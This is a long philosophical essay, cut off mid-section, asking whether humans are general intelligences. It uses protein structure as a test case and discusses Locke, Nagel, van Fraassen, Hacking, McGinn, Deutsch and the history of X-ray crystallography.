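# Are humans general intelligences? The argument from what people cannot perceive, such as protein structure

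## The argument and the terms it depends on

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goal, or to learn many kinds of task, in many kinds of environment. Humans are the usual example. Researchers commonly define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, so how well that definition captures general intelligence depends on whether people are a good example of it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think they are not, and that human intelligence is specialised, strong at whatever mattered to human ancestors and weak elsewhere. The shapes of protein molecules are a convenient test case because people cannot see them or work them out by thought alone, yet scientists have databases full of them.

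Three short comments on an online forum contain much of the dispute. The thread was about whether a superintelligent machine could ever be to people what people are to ants, and the person who started it argued that a motivated human with enough time and equipment could understand anything that any mind can. One commenter asked in reply whether anyone could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The commenter could not, and suspected that no human could, even with the most powerful software short of AI. Someone else asked whether Foldit was evidence to the contrary. In Foldit, an online puzzle described in Scientific American, players with no scientific training start with a partly folded protein on the screen and twist it into a better shape under simple rules. A reply said that Foldit was not evidence to the contrary, because it does much worse than AI systems.

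That last reply changes the question from whether people can do something at all to whether they do it as well as a machine. It also matters that the commenter allowed people to use ordinary software but not AI. Such slips are easy to make, so it helps to write the argument out.

1. A general intelligence can handle any kind of data.
2. There are kinds of data that people cannot perceive or process, and protein structure is one of them.
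3. So people are not general intelligences.

Those who accept this often also argue that human intelligence should not be the model for general intelligence in machines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a closely related argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One co-author, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had publicly disputed the point with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The paper describes people as good at the tasks important to their existence and "completely incapable" of tasks outside that range. Its main examples of human failure are chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards, and echolocation, which some animals use and people mostly do not. It uses proteins instead as an example of a specialised machine's success.

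The argument is valid: if both premises are true and the words keep their meaning, the conclusion follows. The difficulty is what the words mean, and "any" is the easier one to deal with. Taken literally, it means that a single counterexample, such as proteins, is enough to show that people are not general intelligences. But every machine anyone could build would fail too, so the failure is uninformative about people. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so they reject as infeasible any definition of AGI whose scope is literally everything computable. If "any" becomes "many", general intelligence is at least attainable, but one failure no longer rules people out. Somebody would have to say how many kinds of data there are, how to count them, and what share people can manage.

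The word "handle" takes longer, and needs some facts about proteins.

### What a protein is, and why nobody can see its shape

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living body. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, enzymes digest food, and antibodies bind to viruses. *The Structures of Life* (2007), a booklet for general readers from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, compares a protein to a necklace with beads of different shapes. Each bead is an amino acid, a small molecule that comes in 20 standard kinds, and a typical chain has between 50 and 2,000 amino acids. The protein's sequence is the order of the beads. Biologists usually write it as a line of letters, one for each amino acid.

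Some stretches of the chain coil into a corkscrew (an alpha helix), others lie in flattened strips (beta sheets), and these pieces pack against each other until the whole molecule settles into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure. Most proteins finish folding in less than a second, usually with help from other proteins. A scientist can record the structure as a list of coordinates, one set for each atom. A given sequence almost always ends in the same characteristic shape, which is why people hope to compute the shape from the sequence, a task called protein structure prediction. Protein folding is the physical process by which the chain reaches that shape, and a person can know the shape without being able to explain the process.

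People cannot see the individual atoms in a protein because the wavelengths of visible light are too long. Neighbouring atoms are 1.0 to 1.5 ångströms apart, according to Macmillan's textbook section *Three-Dimensional Protein Structure Can Be Determined by X-ray Crystallography and NMR Spectroscopy*. An ångström is one ten-billionth of a metre, and visible light has wavelengths of about 4,000 to 7,000 ångströms. Purdue News Service's *X-ray crystallography* explains that, as a rule of thumb, an object must measure at least half the wavelength of the light used to see it. For visible light, that is at least 2,000 ångströms, more than a thousand times the gap between two atoms. Keener eyesight or a better lens on an ordinary microscope would not help. X-rays with wavelengths of 0.5 to 1.5 ångströms are short enough, but human eyes do not respond to them.

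### Three ways of failing to handle data

A person has a sensory limit when they cannot handle some kind of data because no sense organ registers it. This limit applies to one modality at a time, a modality being a kind of data that a system takes in, such as light, sound, text or atomic coordinates. A person has a processing limit when they have the data but cannot compute the answer from it unaided in the time and memory available. Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for a third limit, where the way the human mind is built prevents a person from ever forming the concepts needed to understand the answer, even when shown it. At first sight, the protein case shows a sensory limit and a processing limit but gives no clear sign of closure.

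People clearly have no organ for sensing atomic coordinates, but of the three limits, this one does the least damage to the claim that humans are general intelligences. *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"* (2025) notes that humans see only a narrow band of light and hear a limited range of frequencies, while quantum mechanics and relativity lie beyond the senses. People reached those theories through data, logic and mathematics. Computers can't sense proteins either, and a prediction program starts from letters that somebody has supplied. An argument that disqualifies people from handling protein structure because they lack the organ would therefore also disqualify the programs that now predict it.

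The forum commenter's question was really about processing. A protein sequence is text, so anyone who can read can take it in, and no sense is missing at that stage. The difficulty is in working out the protein's shape from the sequence. A chain of 100 amino acids contains 4,950 pairs, any of which might end up touching, and whether one pair touches depends on where the rest of the chain has gone. A chain of 2,000 contains nearly two million pairs, too many for anyone to keep track of in their head. Experts recognise some sequence patterns that tend to produce particular features, and could roughly guess some shapes well before modern AI, but this is far from placing every atom.

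The difficulty seems to lie partly in people rather than entirely in the problem. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports on AI models trained on general text, with no special design for biology. The researchers gave them protein sequences and set them tasks such as locating known types of protein segment, spotting the loss of amino acids that an enzyme needs to work, and predicting structure and activity. The models showed an early ability to do this from the sequence alone, using the same letters that an unaided reader cannot interpret. They also made errors, which they stated as confidently as their correct answers, and the researchers did not compare them with specialised methods.

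But some of the difficulty may come from the problem itself. The forum essay *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* points out that the general protein-folding problem is NP-hard in the standard formal models, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with the length of the chain. That would limit computers as much as brains. The essay also says that this result does not show that natural proteins are hard cases. Evolution kept sequences that happened to fold, and these may be unusually easy. The processing limit that counts against people in particular is that they fail on these sequences, while a machine given the same letters can succeed.

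Cognitive closure would be the most serious of the three, because no instrument could make up for it. On this point the protein evidence mostly favours people. Once scientists have a structure, they can display it on a screen, as a ribbon that traces the chain or as a cluster of spheres for the atoms, and rotate it. Before computer graphics, they spent days or weeks building models from rods, balls and wire. As Macmillan describes, a biochemist can use a structure to predict how the protein works, what a mutation would do to it, and what features a drug would need to block it. Most readers can follow some of this reasoning without any training in chemistry. In sickle cell disease, for example, one wrong amino acid makes haemoglobin molecules stick together, and the clumps bend red blood cells out of shape.

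There are two reasons for caution. First, a person might be able to follow the bends of a ribbon on a screen without ever understanding why this sequence produced that shape. Second, proteins may be the wrong place to look for closure. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots, but protein structure is a blind spot that people found, measured and spent decades filling in. If there are things that human minds can never grasp, the best examples are probably ones nobody has thought to mention, and success with proteins is weak evidence about those.

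### Three readings of "general"

Even once the limits are clear, "general" has more than one meaning, so whether humans count as general intelligences depends on which meaning a writer uses.

It can mean breadth of present skill, that is, what someone can do today without further training. An educated adult can plan a journey, walk over rough ground, thread a needle and follow an abstract argument, which is a wide range by the standards of other animals. But very few adults can play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, to use Goldfeder and colleagues' examples. On this reading the examples are persuasive, because almost any individual looks narrow when compared with everything that people can do.

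Generality can also mean the breadth of what a person can learn. People look much more general in this sense, since an adult who knows no chess can learn the game in an afternoon and get fairly good in a few years, or study medicine or plumbing instead. A commenter in a 2014 forum thread on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that human generality might be a capacity to acquire specialised skills as they are needed. The commenter added that this capacity probably works only where a new domain maps easily on to a way of thinking that people already have. This is a guess, but it is useful because it predicts where learning should fail. A biochemist can learn to read a protein structure through years of study, but no known course of study teaches anyone to compute one mentally.

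Goldfeder and colleagues challenge human learning more forcefully, using Magnus Carlsen as their example. Many regard Carlsen as the best chess player in history, and he is about as far as human adaptation to chess has gone, yet a program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. That may be right, but it concerns how well humans can learn a task, whereas generality concerns how wide a range of tasks they can learn. Carlsen did learn chess, so the example counts against human generality only if learning a task means learning it to something like the best standard any system could attain. That requirement is demanding, and a defender of human generality has no obvious reason to accept it.

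"General" can also refer to the breadth of what people can do with tools and with each other. In this sense, the protein example supports the view that humans are general intelligences. Macmillan reports that by the end of 2013, scientists had worked out the structures of nearly 97,000 proteins by X-ray crystallography and nuclear magnetic resonance, two methods that depend on heavy equipment and a great deal of calculation. No unaided person could have worked out even one of these structures, but people working together with these tools worked out all of them without deep learning.

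*Are Human Brains Universal*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, defends something close to the strongest version of this reading. Human civilisation can do useful things that chimpanzees never could, such as launching rockets, but DragonGod sees no comparable list of useful things that a superintelligence could do and humanity could not within the expected lifetime of the universe. On this view, a superintelligence would be faster and more efficient at things people can already do in principle. The claim is hard to test because the tasks that would refute it may be ones no human has imagined. It also allows so much time that a processing limit people needed a billion years to overcome would not count against it, even though that limit would matter to anyone who needed the answer this century.

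Whether tools and colleagues should count is a separate question. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026), which deals with how to judge perception in machines, compares them with individual people and with the expert communities and institutions that maintain collections, databases and scientific literature. There is a good reason to include these groups, since very little of what people know about the world came from one person looking at it unaided. But including them changes the subject of the argument. "People are not general intelligences" began as a claim about a kind of mind, and a laboratory full of equipment is not obviously a mind. Anyone who counts instruments also needs a rule for which ones count. The forum commenter drew the line at AI, which allowed the crystallographer's computer but not the program that predicts structures, and did not explain why the line belonged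 there.

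## Philosophers on limited senses and limited understanding, from Locke to Deutsch

The argument that people cannot handle what they cannot perceive is much older than protein science. The English philosopher John Locke made a version of it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), when many scientists believed that bodies consisted of tiny particles but nobody had seen one. In his chapter on substances, he asked what gold would look like to someone whose senses could pick out its particles. He thought the yellow would vanish and the person would instead see "an admirable texture of parts" of a certain size and shape.

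Locke already knew examples of this from microscopes. Powdered glass is white to the naked eye but transparent under a lens. Blood looks red all through, but a good microscope showed a few red globules in a clear liquid. Locke wondered how the globules would look if magnified a thousand or ten thousand times more, but said this was uncertain. His question was close to asking what a protein looks like, because a red blood cell is over a thousand times wider than a molecule of haemoglobin, the protein that fills it. At a thousand times Locke's magnification, one molecule would have looked almost as big as the whole globule did to him.

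Locke thought people lack such eyes because God fitted human senses to "the conveniencies of life", and sharper ones would get in the way. A person with hearing a thousand times keener would find it harder to sleep in the quietest retreat than people now would in the middle of a sea battle. Someone with "microscopical eyes" might learn how the particles of bodies are arranged, but might also find daylight unbearable and be unable to find the way to market. Such a person could study the particles in a clock's spring but not tell the time. With evolution in place of God, this is close to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people are good at the tasks that matter to their existence.

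Locke held that all ideas come from the senses or from the mind's reflection on its own workings, so people lack ideas where their senses fail. Later in the *Essay* he argued that because the parts of bodies are so minute, people can have no science of bodies in the strict sense, meaning certain knowledge of why bodies behave as they do. But he also distinguished between having no conception of a thing at all and understanding the general kind without knowing the particular case. Particles belonged to the second group, since Locke could describe them as small things with sizes, shapes and motions but didn't know which sizes and shapes they had. Protein structure was a gap of the same sort, and people have filled much of it without any change in their senses.

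### Worlds that other animals perceive

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll compared human senses with those of real animals, rather than with imaginary ones as Locke had. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) he argued that each species lives in its own perceived world, or *Umwelt*, made up of the features of its surroundings that its organs register and its actions depend on. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a patch of bare skin and bites. The mammal's colour and voice are not part of the tick's *Umwelt*.

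The atoms of a protein are missing from the human *Umwelt* in the same way, but Uexküll's own work gives good reason to think people can still find out about them. He described the tick's world from experiments, without perceiving anything as a tick does. His claim concerns what an animal perceives and acts on, and for humans that range can change. Near the end of the book, for example, he gives the astronomer a world of their own, with a telescope as part of the equipment.

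Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) argues that there are facts about experience that human concepts may never capture. Many bats find their way by echolocation, sending out cries and listening for the echoes. A zoologist could learn everything about a bat's ears and nerves and still not know how echolocation feels to the bat. Imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic doesn't help, because that only suggests how it would be for a human to behave like a bat.

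He was much less pessimistic about physical facts. He suggested that a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision could still understand lightning or a rainbow as a physical event, but would never grasp the human idea of how a rainbow looks. People are in roughly the Martian's position with proteins. A protein presumably has no experiences, and creatures with very different senses could discover its shape. If some animal could sense the positions of atoms, people wouldn't know what that was like. This would be a real gap in human knowledge of the animal, but biochemistry could go on without filling it.

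### Whether instruments count as seeing

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen would deny that a biochemist who looks at a protein structure on a screen has seen the protein and so overcome the sensory limit. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he set out constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at truth only about what people can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that someone who accepts a theory on this view need only believe that it is empirically adequate, which roughly means that it is right about observable things.

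"Observable" here means observable by creatures with human bodies. Van Fraassen, quoted in *The Deep Black Sea* (2005), describes the human organism as "a certain kind of measuring apparatus" with built-in limits, which physics and biology will eventually describe in detail. Observability is therefore an ordinary fact about people and things, as being breakable is a fact about a cup. In *Grounded Empiricism*, Votsis counts fish in the Mariana Trench and rocks on Mount Everest as observable even when nobody is looking, because a person's own senses could detect them in the right circumstances. Votsis counts atoms as unobservable, along with nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Nucleotides are about as large as amino acids, so the amino acids in a protein are clearly unobservable too.

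In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen treats a microscope as a machine that makes new things for people to look at, namely images, rather than as a window on to small things. He compares the images to rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations. Everyone sees a rainbow and cameras record it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and two people in different places see it against different bits of cloud. He admits that people can consistently treat microscope images, unlike rainbows, as pictures of real objects, but he denies that they must. When a tree is reflected in water, a person can look at the tree and check how the two match. With a microscope's picture of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, he says that people assume the match without checking it.

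The philosopher Ian Hacking had already offered a way to check whether microscopes show what is really there. He asked whether people see through a microscope in a 1981 paper, and returned to the question two years later in a book chapter, *Microscopes*. There he describes the tiny metal grids that biologists use to keep their place on a specimen. The maker draws a large grid in ink, letters the squares, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Under almost any kind of microscope, the same letters appear in the same squares. People know what the grid should look like because they made it, so it would be very odd to doubt that the microscope shows it correctly.

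His second argument concerns small dots in blood platelets, visible under an electron microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope itself was producing them. He also looked for them with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by a stained specimen and relies on quite different physics. The dots were in the same places on the same lettered squares. Five minutes after examining the pictures, Skaer knew he had been wrong. Hacking says it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes kept producing the same false pattern.

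Hacking adds that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things with it, such as pushing a glass needle into a cell and watching fluid come out. That seems to be how biologists come to trust their instruments. But he concedes that his case, even if it succeeds, doesn't refute van Fraassen's main position. Someone could count cells as observable and still count atoms as unobservable.

Proteins are therefore a harder test than cells. X-ray crystallographers shine X-rays at a crystal of the protein and compute the positions of its atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. For van Fraassen, the spots on the detector are observable and the atoms are part of a theory. A biochemist could use the structure to design a drug, find that the drug worked, and still suspend judgement on whether the atoms exist. This attitude is strange but consistent, and it doesn't support the claim that proteins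 are beyond human understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a constructive empiricist can take scientific theories literally. A biochemist must understand what a theory says about a molecule before suspending judgement on it.

Hacking says we see with an instrument when waves from a source interact with the object and a chain of physical events then produces an image that maps the object well. That chain can include heavy computation. He says that the pilot of a low-flying jet sees the ground on a display, even though a computer has processed the image and compressed the distances. By this standard, determining a good crystal structure arguably counts as seeing the molecule, although the structure is an average over a huge number of copies. One of Hacking's teachers went further and called X-ray diffraction microscopy "the main interface between atomic structure and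 the human mind". The argument from coincidence also applies. Nuclear magnetic resonance depends on different physics from crystallography, so when both methods give the same fold for a protein, the fold is unlikely to be an artifact of either one.

Hacking's test is a problem for the argument that proteins show machines perceive what people can't. He contrasts a processed microscope image with an accurate picture that he paints of a cell he has already studied. The painting isn't a case of seeing the cell, because no waves have passed from the cell to the picture. A structure that a program predicts from a sequence is like the painting. It may be correct to within an atom's width, but the program has had no contact with the molecule. By this test, people who study a protein with X-rays have a better claim to have seen it than the program does.

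### From perceiving to understanding

Even on van Fraassen's strict view, lacking a sense organ doesn't settle what people can think about. Philosophers in a separate tradition ask whether thought has limits of its own. In *Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) named the idea that something inborn limits the kinds of problems people can solve "epistemic boundedness". The limit he discusses comes from a mind's concepts, since a mind can't entertain a hypothesis that no combination of its concepts expresses. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds other sources, including limits on how a mind combines its concepts, how it arrives at hypotheses, and what its hardware can carry out. It also distinguishes the limits of individuals from those of societies.

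On this scheme, the failure to compute a protein's shape mentally looks like a hardware limit on individuals. People have every concept they need to state the problem. With a string of beads, even a child could follow the question of which amino acids end up next to each other. But people can't keep track of thousands of possible contacts at once in their heads, though a society with computers is much less limited in this way.

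In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn (1989) gave the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure can differ between species. Monkeys, unlike people, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He considers that property natural rather than miraculous, but thinks the way human minds form concepts prevents them from grasping it.

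Despite this view, McGinn rejects the inference at the centre of the protein argument, writing that "Perceptual closure does not entail cognitive closure". The two would coincide only in what he calls a Humean mind, after David Hume, who held that ideas are copies of sense impressions. Such a mind could never think about atoms, because it has no impressions of them to copy. Hume thought human minds were like this, but McGinn disagrees. People can form hypotheses about things they have never perceived, and McGinn's example is the molecule. They start from objects they can see and imagine much smaller objects of the same general kind, as when they compare a protein to a necklace or draw it as a ribbon.

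McGinn's argument that people cannot understand consciousness does not extend to proteins. He argues that the senses present things in space, and that no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain why there is experience. He also argues that people cannot infer the missing property from what they observe in the brain, since explaining physical data only ever requires further physical properties. Both steps depend on consciousness being unlike a spatial object, whereas a protein structure is purely spatial and can be written as a list of positions. Proteins are therefore among the things that human minds are well equipped to conceive, whether or not McGinn is right about consciousness.

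He also separates closure from a lack of brainpower. He says our descendants will still fail to explain consciousness, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts about the world from perception and introspection. So a mind can be limited in at least two ways: in how much it can work through, and in which concepts it can form at all. Proteins are very hard for people in the first way and hardly at all in the second, which weakens any argument that uses a processing limit to show that the human mind is the wrong kind of mind.

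In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, the most detailed reply to McGinn, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that he confuses two meanings of "understand". One is representing part of the world correctly, and the other is intuitively grasping the theory that represents it. Either is possible without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics includes the idea that a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can ever find intuitive, but physicists can still use the equations to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's evidence consists of reports of bafflement, which bear only on intuitive grasp. They conclude that his argument fails to show that anything is closed to human minds, though they don't claim to have shown that nothing is.

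They also say that closure requires an obstacle that lies in the mind rather than in the world, holds in principle, and is complete. Human failure at protein structure doesn't meet the last two conditions, since people obtain structures with instruments and then reason about them.

Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is harder to apply to structure prediction. For them, understanding requires a connected set of representations that fits the relevant facts, not just a correct answer. A physicist who uses quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive has such a set, in the form of a theory. A biochemist who gets a protein's structure from a prediction program has an accurate representation of its shape and a program with a good record, but may have no idea why the sequence produces that shape. If people come to rely on such programs and never work out a theory of their own, the protein case will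 be an example of knowing without understanding, and Vlerick and Boudry's reply to McGinn would do little to remedy that.

In a 1991 review that Vlerick and Boudry quote, the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that McGinn had set the outer limits of human thought without first looking at the concepts that new technology has made available. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett also questioned the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, so electrons don't baffle it. People do understand the questions that baffle them, and Dennett took this as a sign that the answers are not closed to them in the way physics is to a monkey.

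McGinn had denied in 1989 that understanding a question guarantees the ability to find its answer, and he suggested that children are often in this position, at least for a while. The example is weaker than he needs, because children may become able to find the answer as they grow up. Protein structure supports Dennett's view, since people could ask what shape a protein had long before they were able to find out. But it is only one case, and the answer turned out to be the same sort of thing the question was about, a shape.

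### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that the world is explicable and that people can explain anything that can be explained. He calls people universal explainers, by analogy with universal computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with the right program and unlimited time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Ordinary computers have the same ability, except that their memory is finite. A laptop is slower than a supercomputer and can hold only smaller problems, but with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation the supercomputer can. Deutsch thinks minds are similar, so that any mind able to create explanations at all could in principle explain whatever any other mind can. Hassabis has also appealed to Turing machines in defence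 of human generality.

Deutsch supports this by asking what advantage a superior mind could have. If it is speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. He repeats Einstein's remark that Einstein and his pencil were cleverer than Einstein alone. If the advantage is something automation could never supply, then part of the world is inexplicable to people in principle, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

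McGinn describes a position that this leaves out. He thinks the theory that explains consciousness is as natural as the theory of how the liver produces bile, and that some other sort of mind might find it easy. He regards the claim that humans can know everything as the dogma, and asks the reader to imagine someone making the same claim about Cro-Magnon man. Deutsch could make that claim, since he thinks the earliest people who could create explanations were already universal. But his case then depends on there being one general ability to explain, with nothing missing from it. The analogy with computers illustrates this idea but doesn't prove it, because Turing's result concerns computation, which mathematicians can define exactly. Nobody has a comparably exact account of what an explanation is, or of how a mind comes up with one.

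A more common objection is that universality in principle doesn't establish what a finite mind can do. The machine in Turing's proof has unlimited memory, while people have limited memory and limited lifespans. Critics of Deutsch on one online forum argued that if a concept is too large for a human mind to hold, then a limit on how much a person can hold is also a limit on which concepts they can have, so the distinction between differences of degree and of kind breaks down. They added that AI systems are finite too, though their limits may be looser.

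A rough calculation with a protein shows how much this can matter. One way to find a protein's shape is to simulate its folding by adding up the forces on each atom, moving every atom slightly, and repeating. Each step usually covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a microsecond, about as fast as any does, takes 500 million steps. Counting the surrounding water, a small protein might involve a million pairs of atoms close enough to affect each other. People can do this calculation in Turing's sense, but at one minute per pair, a person with a pencil would need about a billion years. A million people could take one pair each, but each step depends on the results of the one before, so they would still need about 950 years without sleep.

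Deutsch can fairly reply that nobody needs to do the calculation by hand, because people understood the forces between atoms well enough to write a program that does it. The protein case supports him up to this point, since people built a machine to get round a processing limit that would stop any unaided person. But the generality then belongs to people with computers, so the reply helps only if the question is about people with their tools rather than the mind alone.

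A person may also get the answer without understanding it. One forum critic gave the example of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write out in ordinary notation. With unlimited paper and time, a person could follow the rules to one of these values and understand nothing about the result. The critic said that understanding something means being able to fit it into a picture of the world and do something with it. Another critic similarly said that Einstein's pencil helped because he read what was on the paper and went on thinking about it. The million people doing sums for 950 years would end up with a list of coordinates. They could plot the shape, but somebody would still have to work out why the chain had folded that way.

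There may be no short explanation of a protein's shape, because the shape may depend on so many small forces that any full account would be about as long as the simulation. This would be disappointing for those who think people can explain everything, but it would not particularly favour a higher intelligence, though such a mind might be able to hold the whole account in view at once. Deutsch and his critics disagree about whether that would be a different kind of understanding or just more of the same, and the protein case can't settle the question.

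### Whether people would notice their own blind spots

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defended a related view in a forum post that drew a long debate. Ruthenis argued that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that nearly all humans have it. To have it, a mind must be able to construct a model of any environment and to plan with any model it constructs, without practising first. Ruthenis gave the example of someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing. That person would see from the rules almost at once that the centre square is a good one to take, without first trying random moves.

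Ruthenis argued that humans are fully general partly because science keeps working. If they weren't, the world should contain things they could not make sense of. For example, people might watch octopuses carry out sequences of actions that clearly benefited the octopuses, and never be able to work out how. People don't see such cases. Some animals are better than people at particular things, but people can generally work out what the animal is doing and why it succeeds. The wider universe has also turned out to be intelligible, and Ruthenis added that people find it hard even to imagine a world that isn't.

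Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that people can be smarter than octopuses without being at the top of any scale. Another disputed the history, arguing that animals and the universe were at first as incomprehensible to humans as to other species, and that language gradually changed this by letting people pool what they had learned and build better tools. On this account, no special threshold separates human brains from those of other animals, and the abilities that look general belong to a culture. The same commenter noted that computers have been universal in Turing's sense for decades, and that combining this with planning programs had not produced the jump in ability that Ruthenis's theory seems to predict. Ruthenis answered that language and culture are only useful to a mind that can already plan with unfamiliar ideas, so their presence shows that humans have crossed the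 threshold.

The debate over culture is hard to decide because both sides expect humans to have language and other animals to lack it. The argument from intelligibility relies on the absence of baffling phenomena, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people would be baffled if their minds were limited. If they would usually fail to notice what they couldn't understand, both sides should expect the same absence. People's inability to imagine an unintelligible world is even weaker evidence, since a limited mind would presumably have the same difficulty.

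A pattern that nobody can detect looks like noise, or like detail that isn't worth explaining, rather than like a mystery. To an unaided reader, for example, a protein sequence is a meaningless row of letters, and nothing about it suggests that it determines a shape. Biochemists knew there was something to find because experiments had shown that the same chain folds into the same shape again and again. With only the letters, and no way to measure the shapes, people might have gone on treating a sequence as an arbitrary list, and they would not have felt that there was something they couldn't understand.

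Ruthenis used proteins in the same debate to argue that a superintelligent AI could do science much faster than people. Programs already predicted protein structures better than any method people had designed by hand. This suggested that the existing data had contained the information needed for a better method, and that people had failed to find it. The inference is reasonable and consistent with Ruthenis's view, which allows that human brains have limited computing power. But it also weakens the argument from intelligibility, because the specialists who missed the pattern knew it was there.

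## How protein structures were worked out without being seen, 1912 to 2006

From the 1950s, experimenters worked out the shapes of individual proteins, mostly by X-ray crystallography, without ever seeing one. Crystallographers grew a crystal, photographed a pattern of spots, turned the spots into numbers and the numbers into a map, and built a model to fit the map.

### From a crystal to a pattern of spots

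The method began in 1912, when Walter Friedrich, Paul Knipping and Max von Laue discovered that crystals scatter X-rays into separate beams, as Hendrickson (2023) recounts in *Facing the phase problem*. One molecule scatters X-rays far too weakly for anyone to measure. In a crystal, a huge number of copies sit in regular layers, and the waves they scatter can add up. A wave that reflects from a deeper layer travels further than one that reflects from the layer above, so the two leave in step only if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. In most directions the waves cancel. The physicist Lawrence Bragg wrote the condition for a bright spot as

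nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number.

Suppose a researcher uses X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, and puts a film 100 millimetres behind the sample. A spot appears 31.3 millimetres from the centre of the film, so the beam has turned through 17.4 degrees. The angle θ is half of that, 8.7 degrees, and its sine is 0.151. With n equal to 1, d is 1.54 divided by 0.302, or 5.1 ångströms. That distance is about 60 million times smaller than the one the researcher measured on the film with a ruler.

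Proteins were difficult because their crystals contain a lot of water and fall apart when they dry. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) took X-ray photographs of the digestive enzyme pepsin. Dry crystals gave only "a vague blackening", according to *Golden oldies*, a guide to classic crystallography papers, but crystals sealed in thin glass tubes with their own liquid gave clear spots. Hodgkin had first read about the method in a 1925 book for schoolchildren, which she quoted in her Nobel lecture, *The X-Ray Analysis Of Complicated Molecules* (1964). The book described X-rays as letting people "see" atoms, a word that van Fraassen would have disputed. In 1934 nobody could work out the arrangement of pepsin's atoms from the spots.

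### The missing phases

The lens in an eye or a microscope gathers scattered light and recombines it into an image. No lens can do this for the X-rays that crystallographers use, so they have to recombine the waves by calculation. X-rays scatter from electrons, and each spot corresponds to one regular ripple in the density of electrons through the crystal. Adding all the ripples together gives the density at every point, and atoms lie where it is high. Along a single line, the sum is

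density at x = sum over all spots of A cos(2πhx − φ)

where h is the number of times the ripple repeats in one unit of the crystal, A is its height, and φ is its phase, which fixes where the crests fall. The brightness of a spot gives A. The film does not record φ, so a crystallographer knows how tall every ripple is but not where to put it, and ripples in the wrong places add up to a meaningless map.

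Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin in 1937, when many scientists thought its structure was out of reach. In the early 1950s he found that he could recover the phases by attaching mercury atoms to the protein without disturbing the rest of the crystal. A mercury atom has 80 electrons and a carbon atom has six, so mercury scatters X-rays much more strongly. *Introduction to phasing* gives an estimate by Francis Crick and Beatrice Magdoff that one mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the brightness of the spots by 25% on average. Comparing the patterns with and without mercury shows where the mercury is, because a few atoms are much easier to locate than thousands. Perutz could then calculate the mercury's contribution to each spot, including its phase.

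For example, suppose for one spot the protein's wave has a height of 10, the mercury's has a height of 3, and the two together have a height of 12. The combined height would be 13 if the waves were exactly in step and 7 if they were exactly opposed. A height of 12 means they are about 54 degrees out of step. That leaves two possible phases, because the protein's wave may be ahead of the mercury's or behind it. A second heavy atom in a different place gives another pair of possibilities, and the true phase is the one in both pairs. Crystallographers had to repeat this for hundreds or thousands of spots, with errors in every measurement.

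### Pauling's folded paper

While Perutz was still stuck, the American chemist Linus Pauling asked which shapes the chemistry of the chain would allow. He worked on keratin, the protein in hair. Its fuzzy X-ray pattern showed little more than a repeat every 5.1 ångströms, the spacing in the calculation above. In the late 1930s he could not find a chain shape that fitted this pattern, so he had his research group measure small molecules related to proteins. *Structural helix* explains that he already knew that the group of atoms joining one amino acid to the next is flat. The chain can therefore turn only at the two bonds on either side of each amino acid's central carbon atom.

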